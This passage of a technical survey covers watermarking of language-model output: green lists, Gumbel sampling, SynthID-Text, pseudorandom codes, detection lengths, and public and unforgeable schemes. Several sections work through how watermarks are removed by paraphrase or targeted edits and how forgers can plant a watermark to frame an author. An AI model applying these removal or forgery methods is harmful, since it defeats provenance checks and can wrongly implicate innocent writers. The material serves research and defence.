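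The theory assumes that the detector computes a given number, such as $r$, from each token and the key, and optimises only how to combine these numbers. The paper reports that finding the best number to compute is fundamentally difficult. It also leaves open how to compare watermarks fairly when each has its own detection rule.

The text itself sets a minimum length for detection, whatever score the detector uses. A run of 14 choices between two equally likely options has only 16,384 possible outcomes. To catch a distortion-free watermark every time, the detector must flag at least one of these outcomes for every key. An unmarked answer from the same model will match a flagged outcome more than 6 times in 100,000, which is too often, so the minimum is 15 tokens. The biased-coin rule could reach this minimum if the detector knew the probabilities, because every choice would then have to agree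 with its number.

Adding up scores may also be the wrong approach when few tokens carry a signal. Xie and colleagues studied this case for their unbiased green-list variant. They assume that a share $n^{-a}$ of a text's $n$ tokens still carry the watermark, and that the language model gives red tokens a total probability of $n^{-b}$ at those positions. For long texts, adding up the scores works if $a + b < 1/2$. A method called higher criticism, which checks whether the text has too many individually suspicious tokens, works whenever $a + 2b < 1$, and no test works when $a + 2b > 1$. In simulations and on real models, however, the sum was more robust, especially for short texts.

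For green lists, Cai and colleagues optimised the watermark instead of the detector. They allowed a different bonus for every token at every position and looked for the bonuses that achieved a given average rise in the probability of green with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The best solution uses one constant bonus throughout, as the original scheme does, but the size of the bonus depends on the prompt. This differs from Wouters's rule, which switches the bias on and off, because Wouters measured distortion by perplexity.

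### Measurements on language models

In 2026, Park and colleagues compared nine watermarks on Wikipedia and news text in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic. They used a different open model of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for each language, including Llama 3.2 1B for English and Qwen2.5 0.5B for Chinese. Each text had at most 256 tokens, and the temperature was 0.7. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of language and text type. Its second column gives the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one.

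| Watermark | Watermarked text scores higher | Detected at 5% false positives | Shift in median perplexity | Shift in repetition (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 99.8% | 99.5% | 1.29 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel sampling | 98.8% | 97.8% | 1.31 | 0.071 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0.004 |

Gumbel sampling did slightly worse than green lists, though it did better in the artificial example. Repetition is a likely reason, because repeated phrases provide little new evidence and Gumbel sampling changed the measure of repeated wording more than ten times as much as green lists did. Repetition may also explain why Gumbel sampling shifted perplexity as much as green lists did, even though it preserves each token's probability on average over keys.

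All three watermarks are easy to detect at this length and error rate, and the differences between them are small. But a rate of 5% is more than 1,600 times as lenient as 3 in 100,000, so the ranking may change at a stricter threshold. These models are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

Fernandez and colleagues' older experiment is more informative about strict thresholds. They generated 10,000 answers per setting with Guanaco-7B, a chat model from 2023, and allowed 1 false positive in 100,000. To compare watermarks of similar strength, they measured how close in meaning each answer was to the unwatermarked one, on a scale where 1 means identical. With one token of context, Gumbel sampling at temperature 1.0 caught 66% of answers at a similarity of 0.59, and green lists with $\delta = 3$ caught 77% at 0.60. With weaker settings, Gumbel sampling caught 35% and green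 lists caught 41%, both at 0.62. Green lists had a modest advantage, but only with a suitable $\delta$, since they caught just 2% at $\delta = 1$.

Piet and colleagues measured the required length on book reports, stories and invented news articles of up to 1,024 tokens, generated by Llama 2 7B. At low temperatures, where green lists did best, half of the texts became detectable within 60 tokens. That figure is for a p-value of 0.02, or about two standard deviations. The required length grows with the square of the threshold, so detection at four standard deviations would take roughly 230 tokens. This is about twice the 110 tokens for the artificial text, which is plausible for a chat model with somewhat less than one real choice per token.

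Text watermarked with inverse transform sampling (ITS), the other rule that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed, is generally harder to detect than text watermarked with Gumbel sampling. Xie and colleagues describe this as typical of inverse transform methods, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same when they compared ITS with EXP, their version of Gumbel sampling.

Which scheme needs the least text depends on the bias the provider accepts and how many likely options there are for each token. Green lists can need less text than Gumbel sampling if the bias is large enough, but their detector still gets only a colour from each token. If every token were chosen from 1,000 equally likely options, green lists with $\delta = 2$ would need 28 tokens and Gumbel sampling only 2.

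### The four schemes side by side

The third column covers the scheme of Christ and colleagues, and the last covers EXP, the Gumbel version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme. The lengths are typical values for the artificial texts, at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

| | Green lists | Gumbel sampling | Seed from the opening | Long shared key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software changes | The probabilities | The source of randomness | The source of randomness, after the seed | The source of randomness |
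| Where the keyed randomness comes from | Key and context | Key, context and candidate token | Key, the answer's opening and the position | A shared list of numbers, from a random starting point |
| Guarantee for the output | None, even for one token | Distortion-free for one token, and for one text with masking | Undetectable, even over many texts | Distortion-free for one text no longer than the key |
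| Detection test | Count of green tokens | Sum of $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ | A similar sum over bits, for every possible seed | Lowest alignment cost over all starting points, compared with fresh keys |
| Tokens needed, every token a choice | 110 | 84 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Tokens needed, one choice in five | 2,760 | 1,700 | 38,000 | 2,830 |

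## Editing, forgery and public detection

The lengths above apply to unedited text. Most people who use a model's output change some of its words, and a few do so to remove the watermark. The damage an edit does to the watermark depends mainly on how many earlier tokens the software feeds into the pseudorandom function.

### How far one edit reaches

If the function reads the previous $h$ tokens, replacing one token can ruin $h+1$ scores. The detector computes an unrelated colour or number for the new token. It does the same for each of the next $h$ tokens, because their context included the replaced token.

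If someone replaces a random share $s$ of the tokens, a token's score survives only if that token and the $h$ tokens before it all survive, which has probability $(1-s)^{h+1}$.

| Tokens replaced | Scores left, no context | One token of context | Four tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

Scores ruined by editing still add noise, so the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the share of scores that survive. If one token in five is replaced in the artificial text where every token is a choice between two equally likely options, green lists with one token of context need about 270 tokens instead of 110, and Gumbel sampling with four tokens of context needs about 660 instead of 84. Gumbel sampling loses its advantage because of the longer context, not the sampling rule.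 A fixed green list, which uses no context, needs about 170 tokens.

Editing one token can also change the colours of the tokens after it, an effect Kirchenbauer and colleagues call attack amplification. With $h = 5$ and half the vocabulary green, one changed token gives the next five tokens new lists, which turns 2.5 of them red on average if all five were green. To limit this, they make a token's colour depend on the token itself and only one of the $h$ tokens before it, chosen by a keyed rule. A change to one of those $h$ tokens then affects the colour with probability $1/h$, so an edit affects about two tokens' scores on average, however long the context is. The SelfHash variant uses the same idea.

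The entropy-based seed of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is much more fragile, since changing one token in it ruins every score in the block. If someone replaces one token in a hundred at random, a 64-token seed stays intact 53% of the time. If they replace one in twenty, it stays intact 4% of the time. Renewing the seed gives the detector more chances in a long text, but each chance requires an intact seed.

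*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a conflict in choosing the context length: longer contexts tolerate fewer errors, but shorter ones repeat sooner. A scheme with a context of $\ell$ bits tolerates only an error rate well below $1/\ell$, and its contexts begin to repeat after roughly $2^{\ell/2}$ samples. At 40 bits, the tolerable error rate is already well below 2.5% of the bits. The scheme of Kuditipudi et al. avoids this conflict by using a long shared key instead of context, which is why it did so well in their 35-token editing tests, but it is not undetectable.

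### Two hundred changes in a thousand tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues work out a worst case for the hard rule, with one token of context and half the vocabulary green. An unedited text of 1,000 tokens is entirely green and scores $z = 31.6$. An attacker who knows every list then changes 200 tokens, each time choosing a red token that also turns the next token red. This produces at most 400 red tokens and leaves 600 green ones, so

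$$z = \frac{600 - 500}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 6.3,$$

with a p-value of about $10^{-10}$. An attacker who doesn't know the lists would produce only about 200 red tokens, which leaves $z$ at about 19. The authors conclude that removing the watermark from a long text takes changes to roughly a quarter of its tokens or more.

That conclusion depends on the hard rule and the short context. Under the soft rule with $\delta = 2$, the artificial text has about 690 green tokens in 1,000, so 64 well-chosen changes bring it below $z = 4$. With four tokens of context, one change can turn up to five tokens red, and 88 changes are enough even under the hard rule. An attacker needs the key to choose these changes, and most people who edit a text do not have it.

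### Paraphrase by people and machines

In a June 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested attackers who knew the text was watermarked but did not know the lists. LLaMA-7B wrote the text with the LeftHash watermark, which uses one token of context. GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a paraphrasing model, then rewrote it. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one.

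The detection AUC was above 0.999 before GPT-3.5 paraphrased the watermarked texts. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, cutting the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens, which made detection harder. The watermark remained detectable because paraphrases reuse names, long words and short phrases from the original.

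A detector with a high AUC can still miss most marked texts at a strict threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.9 puts their averages 1.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold four standard deviations above the unmarked average would then catch about one paraphrase in seventy.

The researchers also asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to paraphrase watermarked answers from the chat model Vicuna, removing the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. They offered three $100 gift certificates to the students who did this best. The students weakened the watermark more than either machine paraphraser did. Even so, the average detection score of their texts reached the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 after about 800 tokens.

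The paper also gives a formula for how long a weakened text must be. If the share of green tokens is $\gamma(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of $\gamma$, the average text reaches a score of $z$ after

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

tokens. Working backwards from 800 tokens, the students' texts were about 32% green, where chance gives 25%. A surplus this small is enough in a long essay but not in a single paragraph.

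Another common kind of editing is pasting watermarked passages into a longer human text, which dilutes the score. The paper reports an AUC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a text of 600, but elsewhere gives a figure below 0.85 for the same proportion, perhaps because the number of fragments differed. The WinMax detector looks for the highest-scoring stretch of text, which helped most when only a tenth of the text was watermarked. Checking text against a database of the model's past outputs worked at least as well as the watermark on paraphrases but worse on these mixed texts.

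### The impossibility theorem

Paraphrasing aims to keep the meaning of a text, but a cheating student only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, start from this observation. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and they prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

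1. The attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt at least as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality with a probability bounded away from zero, and enough of these changes lead to what is practically a random good answer, whatever the starting point.

The proof relies on the low false positive rate that any useful detector must have. Only a small share of all good answers can carry the watermark, or the detector would too often flag text the model did not write. An attacker who reaches a random good answer has therefore almost certainly removed the watermark. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of which scheme the provider uses, and can be much less capable than the watermarked model.

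Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news text from Llama 2 7B. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a fixed green list and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the long shared key. GPT-4's comparisons slightly favored the original texts, by an average of 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only the attacks that succeeded.

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which have to survive only a specified set of changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. Weak watermarks can still be used to keep a model's output out of training data and to make cheating less convenient. The theorem also does not establish how many changes an attacker needs in practice, which depends on how quickly the random changes make the text independent of the original.

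Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text from Llama 3.1 70B, using green lists and two related schemes. In 4,555 tests, language models always identified which of two original texts an edited text came from, even after hundreds of changes. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on F1, a measure of accuracy, against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or only about 10% when counting only texts that human reviewers found no worse than the original.

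The attacks of 2025 fell well short of the theorem's ideal attacker, but these results do not refute the theorem. An attacker also does not need to erase every trace of the original. A story can keep its plot and still lose its watermark, as must have happened in the successful attacks. Better models may also bring the first assumption closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to become easier for this reason, and because a capable model can obey a prompt so restrictive that it leaves almost no freedom for a watermark.

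### Undetectable watermarks that survive edits

Theorists have shown that a watermark can be both undetectable and robust to more limited editing. Each row of the table gives the assumption behind a proof and the edits the proof covers.

| Design | Cryptographic assumption | Condition on the text | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded blocks | One-way functions exist | One block with enough empirical entropy | Any edits outside that block, none inside it |
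| Pseudorandom code | Learning Parity with Noise, in one of two versions | High entropy | Cropping, and random substitutions at any constant rate below one half |
| Pseudorandom code for deletions | The same | High entropy and few repeated words | The same, plus random deletions at any constant rate below one |
| Indexing code | Local weak pseudorandom functions exist | Entropy at a constant fraction of the maximum, large vocabulary | A constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even if an attacker chooses them |

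An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. This redundancy normally creates visible patterns, but Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like fresh random strings to any efficient observer without the key. Someone with the key can recognise the codewords even after damage.

The software draws a new codeword for each stretch of an answer and uses its bits in place of ordinary random bits. Suppose the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.8. The software writes 1 if the codeword has a 1 at that position, and writes 1 with probability 0.6 if the codeword has a 0. On average the probability of a 1 is still 0.8, and the written bit agrees with the codeword 70% of the time. The finished text is therefore a copy of the codeword with errors. Predictable words and later edits both add errors, and the decoder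 has to work despite the combined total.

The secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions whose bits add up to an even number in the codeword, before the software adds random noise. In unrelated text, about half the checks fail. The detector flags a text if the share of failed checks is below $1/2 - r^{-1/4}$, where $r$ is the number of checks, so with 10,000 checks the threshold is 40%. If each check covers three bits and the text agrees with the noiseless codeword in 90% of positions, about 24% of checks fail. At 70% agreement, about 47% fail, and the detector misses the text.

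Checks that use few positions tolerate more errors, but an attacker could find such checks by trying every combination of positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

Christ and Gunn's proof of undetectability relies on Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the assumption that noisy codewords from a random linear code look random. The proof needs either LPN to hold against attackers running in time up to $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, or LPN to hold against polynomial-time attackers along with a second assumption, planted XOR, that a hidden parity check is hard to detect. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the parameters in the first version, so Christ and Gunn changed them. They also fixed a mistake in the robustness proof by masking each codeword with a secret random string.

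These theorems cover random substitutions and deletions of bits, but a person editing text chooses which words to change and changes them whole. In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra show that a small change to the proof covers substitutions that an attacker chooses. They object that the theorem for deletions treats the language model as if it added independent errors to the codeword, although earlier words in a real text strongly influence later ones.

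Their own scheme handles deletions and insertions by treating each token as the number of a position in a hidden codeword, so deleting a word removes one position number without shifting the others. The proof needs a vocabulary that grows with the security parameter, and the fraction of edits it allows is constant but may be small. It also assumes "local weak" functions, which need to look random only on random inputs and whose outputs each depend on just a few input bits. For a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, the maximum entropy is 16.6 bits per token, so a text with 2 bits per token has 12% of the maximum.

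*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* objects that vocabularies do not grow this way in practice, and considers none of the earlier undetectable schemes practical. Its practical scheme handles insertions, deletions and substitutions but has no proof of undetectability. Its second scheme is undetectable, assuming that a sparse version of Learning Parity with Noise is hard.

A 2025 code by Christ, Golowich, Gunn, Moitra and Wichs removed the need for a large vocabulary. According to *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026), it was the first code on bits to tolerate a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The code requires a secret key and relies on a less standard assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. The 2026 paper develops public-key codes for such edits over vocabularies of constant size, but describes the theory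 as far from satisfactory.

### Many prompts and many users

Most proofs of robustness consider one answer to one fixed prompt. Real users send several prompts, base later ones on earlier answers and combine the results. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach call a scheme adaptively robust if its guarantee still holds for such users.

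The detector in the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has provably only a negligible probability of missing a text that contains at least one high-entropy block copied word for word from any of the model's answers. The proof relies on seeds almost never repeating, so the other answers give the user no useful information about the pseudorandom numbers behind the copied block.

"Adaptive" here describes how the user chooses prompts, and the theorem allows no edits inside the block. The theorem also requires the block to be at least about 9 million tokens long when $\lambda = 128$ and the text has 2 bits of entropy per token, although a detector with a practical threshold would need far fewer.

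The same paper extends watermarks to identify individual users. Its motivating example is a scammer who has a chatbot write romantic messages to victims. A messaging platform can ban the scammer, but the scammer can move to another platform. If the watermark contained a user number, the model's provider could close the scammer's chatbot account or help the police.

If every user had a separate key, the detector would have to try them all, and the paper cites a figure of more than 180 million monthly ChatGPT users. Its method uses two keys for each bit of a hidden message, so 28 bits and 56 keys are enough to give each of those users a different number. The method assigns the numbers with a fingerprinting code, which film distributors can also use to trace leaked copies, so that it can handle groups who mix their outputs. If the group is no larger than a set limit and enough text survives,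 the detector identifies at least one member and nobody outside the group.

Tracing needs much more text than detection. Each block reveals one randomly chosen bit of the message, so seeing all 28 bits with 99.9% probability takes about 280 blocks, or 28,000 tokens at 100 tokens per block, even without a fingerprinting code. Short texts remain detectable as before, but the provider cannot trace them.

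### Why a shared key cannot be published

Aaronson's warning that a published key would help forgers applies to all four original schemes, because the detector uses the same secret as the generator. With the key to a green-list scheme, a forger can see which words are green and favor them, even when writing by hand.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues offer both public and private detection. In public mode, the hash function and the lists are open, so a social media platform can check posts itself, but everyone is then in the position of the worst-case attacker above. In private mode, the provider keeps the key and answers queries through an online service. It has to watch for people who submit many small variations of one text, since they can learn from each answer whether a change helped. The provider can also make the lists harder to learn by choosing one of several keys at random for each text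 the model generates and making every word green under half of the keys. The detector then has to run one test per key and correct for the number of tests.

In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) raise two problems with a private detection service. A patient who wants to know whether a model wrote a medical summary may not want to send the summary to the model's provider. And if someone accuses the provider of producing harmful text, a court can hardly rely on that provider to run the test.

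One publicly detectable scheme replaces the shared key with a digital signature, which the provider creates with a private key and anyone can verify with a public one. The software first generates an opening without a watermark and signs a hash of it. It adds error correction to the signature and masks the result with a second hash of the opening. It then hides one bit in each of the following blocks by regenerating the block until its hash equals the required bit, which takes two attempts on average. The detector reads the bits from the text and checks the signature against the opening.

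The scheme assumes that every block has enough entropy to offer real alternatives, although the error correction can tolerate some predictable blocks. It also requires a lot of text. At one bit per ten-token block, a 300-bit signature would need 3,000 tokens even before error correction.

An attacker who has the public key and many watermarked texts cannot produce a new text that passes the test without copying a long stretch of genuine output. But the detector is only guaranteed to find the watermark if a long enough unbroken stretch of tokens survives, so light editing throughout an essay can defeat it. Private green lists tolerate scattered edits but require readers to trust whoever holds the key.

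Christ and Gunn's scheme combines a secret-key detector that tolerates errors with a public test that identifies which part of a text came from the model. Nobody can forge a text that passes the public test. An edited text may fail the public test but still pass the secret-key one.

### Forgery and the innocent author

Someone could reword an author's essay so that it carries a model's watermark, then circulate it under the author's name. The detector might report a p-value of one in a billion, and a longer forgery would produce an even smaller one. But the p-value is calculated on the assumption that the text is unrelated to the key, and the forged essay was reworded to match it, so the result is not evidence that the author used the model. The author would have to rely on drafts, witnesses or an earlier copy to show that the essay was altered. A provider could likewise be wrongly blamed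 for a threat or a libel if someone put its watermark on the text.

Soundness does not help, because it does not cover text that draws on watermarked output. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that the guarantee therefore excludes some honest writers too. Someone who reads a model's answer and writes a substantially different text may still reuse enough of its phrases for the new text to correlate with the key. As watermarked text spreads, even people who never use the model may pick up some of its wording.

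An ordinary digital signature prevents forgery by rejecting any text that differs from the signed one, but a robust watermark must accept small differences. Lin and colleagues therefore call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker who has seen many watermarked answers can produce a text that passes the test but differs greatly from all of them.

Their construction divides an answer into blocks and hides in each block a signature of the previous block. The software signs a short digest of the block instead of its exact words. The verifier can use this digest to tell whether a later version of the block differs in only a limited number of positions.

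Closeness alone doesn't protect against a small edit that reverses the meaning. If a model writes that a drug is unsafe for children and someone changes "unsafe" to "safe", the text still passes as the model's work. Lin and colleagues address this with recoverability, which lets the verifier reconstruct the original passage from the edited one. A reader could then see that the model had written "unsafe". A teacher could also compare a student's essay with the model's original passages and judge whether the student's use of the model was permitted.

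The secret-key version tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions. It assumes a strong form of Learning Parity with Noise, collision-resistant hash functions and secure signatures. The public-key version builds on the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues and tolerates only a fraction that shrinks as the blocks get longer. Both compare blocks position by position, so their guarantees don't cover inserted or deleted words. Neither version guarantees that the last block is close to anything the model wrote.

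*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a more general method that works only if three components are available: a function whose output survives the permitted edits, a secure signature, and a way to hide both the signature and the function's output in a finished text so that they survive the same edits.

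## SynthID-Text and its use in Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both watermark their text with versions of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The watermark uses a secret key, so readers depend on whoever holds the key to check for it. Like Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text uses the key and the context to assign numbers to each possible next token, but it chooses between tokens in a knockout tournament.

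### How the tournament picks a token

The software goes through four steps for every new token:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual, including any adjustment for temperature.
2. A pseudorandom function takes the key and the preceding tokens (four in the *Nature* experiments) and gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates at random from the model's probabilities. A tournament of $m$ rounds needs $2^m$ candidates, and a likely token usually appears among them many times.
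4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first value wins, and a fair coin settles ties. The winners form new pairs and compare their second values, and so on until one candidate remains.

Suppose the model is choosing between "grey" and "overcast", each with probability 1/2, and the tournament has one round. The software draws two candidates. Half the time they are the same word, so the values make no difference. Otherwise, the word with the higher value wins. The table shows the four equally likely combinations of values.

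| Value of "grey" | Value of "overcast" | Probability of writing "grey" | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Averaged over keys, "grey" keeps its probability of 1/2. But the word the software writes has an average value of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key, and the detector tests for this difference.

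Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the average value of the winner for any set of probabilities:

$$\frac34 - \frac14\sum_k p_k^2.$$

For the earlier choice between "grey" (0.73) and "overcast" (0.27), the average is 0.60. For a choice between "Obama" (0.99) and one other token, it is 0.505, so a nearly certain word again carries almost no signal.

Later rounds add less because each starts from the probabilities the previous round produced. In the example, the first round makes one word three times as likely as the other under half of all keys, which leaves less uncertainty for the second round to use. The average value is 0.609 in the second round, about 0.55 in the tenth and about 0.51 in the thirtieth.

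Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that length would need more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can compute the winner's probabilities directly. If token $k$ has probability $p_k$ before a round and value $g_k$ in it, and $r$ is the total probability of all tokens with value 1, its probability after the round is

$$p_k' = p_k\,(1 + g_k - r).$$

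The software applies this formula 30 times, then draws one token from the result. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, this increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and green lists 0.28%.

### Why two competitors preserve the probabilities

The formula also shows why the method is distortion-free for one token. A token's value is 1 under half of all keys, so $g_k - r$ averages to zero over all keys. With three or more candidates in each match, the gains and losses no longer cancel. For example, one round might have "grey" at probability 0.73 and "overcast" at 0.27. If only "grey" has value 1, it wins unless every candidate is "overcast", but if only "overcast" has value 1, "grey" wins only if every candidate is "grey".

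| Candidates per match | "grey" favoured | "overcast" favoured | Average over all keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

A third candidate makes the watermark stronger. For two equally likely words, it raises the winner's average value from 0.625 to 0.688. But it also lowers the probability of the word the model preferred, as green lists do. Dathathri and colleagues therefore offer a distortion-free setting with two candidates per match and a distorting one with more, for providers who would accept some loss of quality in return for easier detection.

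On its own, using two candidates guarantees only the one-token property. Dathathri and colleagues add repeated-context masking within each answer, which makes their standard setting distortion-free for one text. The software can store the contexts of the last $K$ answers, which extends the guarantee to $K$ texts but leaves more tokens unmarked. Most of their experiments use $K = 1$, and they acknowledge that this reduces the variety among answers.

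### How the detector scores a text

The simplest detector recomputes every token's values and averages them over all tokens and rounds, without needing the model or the prompt. In text unrelated to the key, each value is like a fair coin flip, so the number of 1s in $T$ tokens and $m$ rounds follows a binomial distribution with $mT$ flips. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this distribution to give each token a p-value. As with the other schemes, the calculation assumes the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

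In the artificial text from the earlier comparison, where every token is an even choice between two options, a single round would need 256 tokens for the average text to reach four standard deviations. Thirty rounds need about 85. With only two options, the later rounds add mostly noise, so a detector that ignored everything after round 12 would need only about 65. Giving the early rounds more weight lowers this further, to about 50 tokens with the best fixed weights for this text.

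Dathathri and colleagues also propose such a weighted average, but the benefit depends on the text. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* reports that weighted and plain averages perform almost equally well, especially at high temperatures. That makes sense, because a model with many likely options still has uncertainty in the later rounds.

SynthID-Text's main detector is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text to learn how the values are distributed in each. It then estimates the probability that a new text carries the watermark. It can also return no verdict when the probability is inconclusive, so that the verdicts it does give meet a chosen error rate.

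Sander and colleagues chose not to use this detector in their own tests. A provider can't tell from an estimated probability where to set a threshold that would guarantee, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. The estimate also depends on the texts used to train the detector, as it does for ordinary AI classifiers. The binomial test avoids both problems but misses more watermarked text.

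### How close it comes to Gumbel sampling

In Gumbel sampling, the key and the context settle the choice completely. A tournament leaves some of it to ordinary chance, and each further round leaves less. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, make the connection precise. They define the strength of a distortion-free watermark as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities under one key, $P_K$, and the model's own, $P$. If $H$ is the entropy, then

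$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_K \,\|\, P)\big] = H(P) - \mathbb{E}_K\big[H(P_K)\big].$$

The watermark's strength cannot exceed the model's entropy, and it equals the entropy only if the key and context completely determine the next token. Gumbel sampling reaches this maximum, and tournament sampling approaches it as the number of rounds grows. A detector that doesn't know the model's probabilities cannot use all of this strength.

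The remaining randomness gives SynthID-Text more varied answers than Gumbel sampling, as *MirrorMark* (2026) notes. The difference at any one word is small. If two users reach the same even choice between "grey" and "overcast" under the same key, 30 rounds of the tournament give them different words about 3% of the time. Gumbel sampling never does, and ordinary sampling does 50% of the time. After a hundred such choices, though, fewer than one pair of answers in ten would still be identical, and once two answers differ, their contexts differ too.

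In the translation test by Wu and colleagues, a fixed key changed translation quality about as much under SynthID-Text as under the long-key version of Gumbel sampling.

### The experiments in *Nature*

To compare how well each scheme's watermark could be detected, Dathathri and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The test set for the distortion-free schemes had 10,000 prompts, and human answers to 10,000 questions were the unmarked text. All schemes used four tokens of context and masked repeated contexts. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the human answers.

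SynthID-Text detected more texts than Gumbel sampling at the same length. The advantage was largest at low temperatures, where the model has little entropy. The distorting version also detected substantially more 200-token texts than green lists did for the same rise in log-perplexity.

Part of the advantage over Gumbel sampling may come from the detector. SynthID-Text used its trained detector by default. With a plain average instead, it needs about as many tokens in the artificial text as Aaronson's score does (85 and 84). The 1% threshold is also far too lenient for accusing anyone. Chen and colleagues later tested SynthID-Text at stricter thresholds, on passages that two open models wrote to continue web text.

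| Model | Length in tokens | Detected at 1 false positive in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 150 | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 250 | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 73.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 250 | 91.9% | 75.0% |

Making each round weaker could improve these rates by leaving more entropy for later rounds. Mixing the result of each round with 20% of the probabilities from before it raised detection of 150-token Llama texts at the strictest threshold from 61.9% to 67.1%. The change keeps the scheme distortion-free for one token.

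The *Nature* paper reports an experiment in Gemini in which Google sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over roughly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

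In a smaller controlled study, human raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 ELI5 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Perplexity and scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ significantly either.

These results agree with the proof that the average quality of a single answer stays the same. The live test makes a large loss of quality very unlikely, though thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure and many users never give one. Neither human test could reveal a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt, because users and raters judged each answer alone or against an unwatermarked one.

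### Making it fast enough for a large service

Many providers speed up their models with speculative sampling. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, accepting some and replacing the first one it rejects. A watermark can interfere with this, because the accepted token has to depend on the key even though the draft model proposed it.

Dathathri and colleagues give two solutions. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the model down. The other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark, so they trained a version of their detector to recover some of the loss. When they tested the fast method with Gemma 2B proposing three tokens at a time to Gemma 7B, the larger model accepted about as many tokens as it did without a watermark.

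Other researchers had proved that no method could always have both full speed and full watermark strength. He et al. avoided this limit by making the decision to accept or reject a draft token also depend on the key. They prove that this preserves both the maximum strength and the usual speed.

### The European marking duty

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* announced the text watermark in May 2024, and by October Google was using it in Gemini and its paid version, Gemini Advanced. The *Nature* paper describes this as the first large deployment of a text watermark that its authors know of. No law then required text watermarks, and OpenAI did not use Aaronson's scheme because it feared losing customers.

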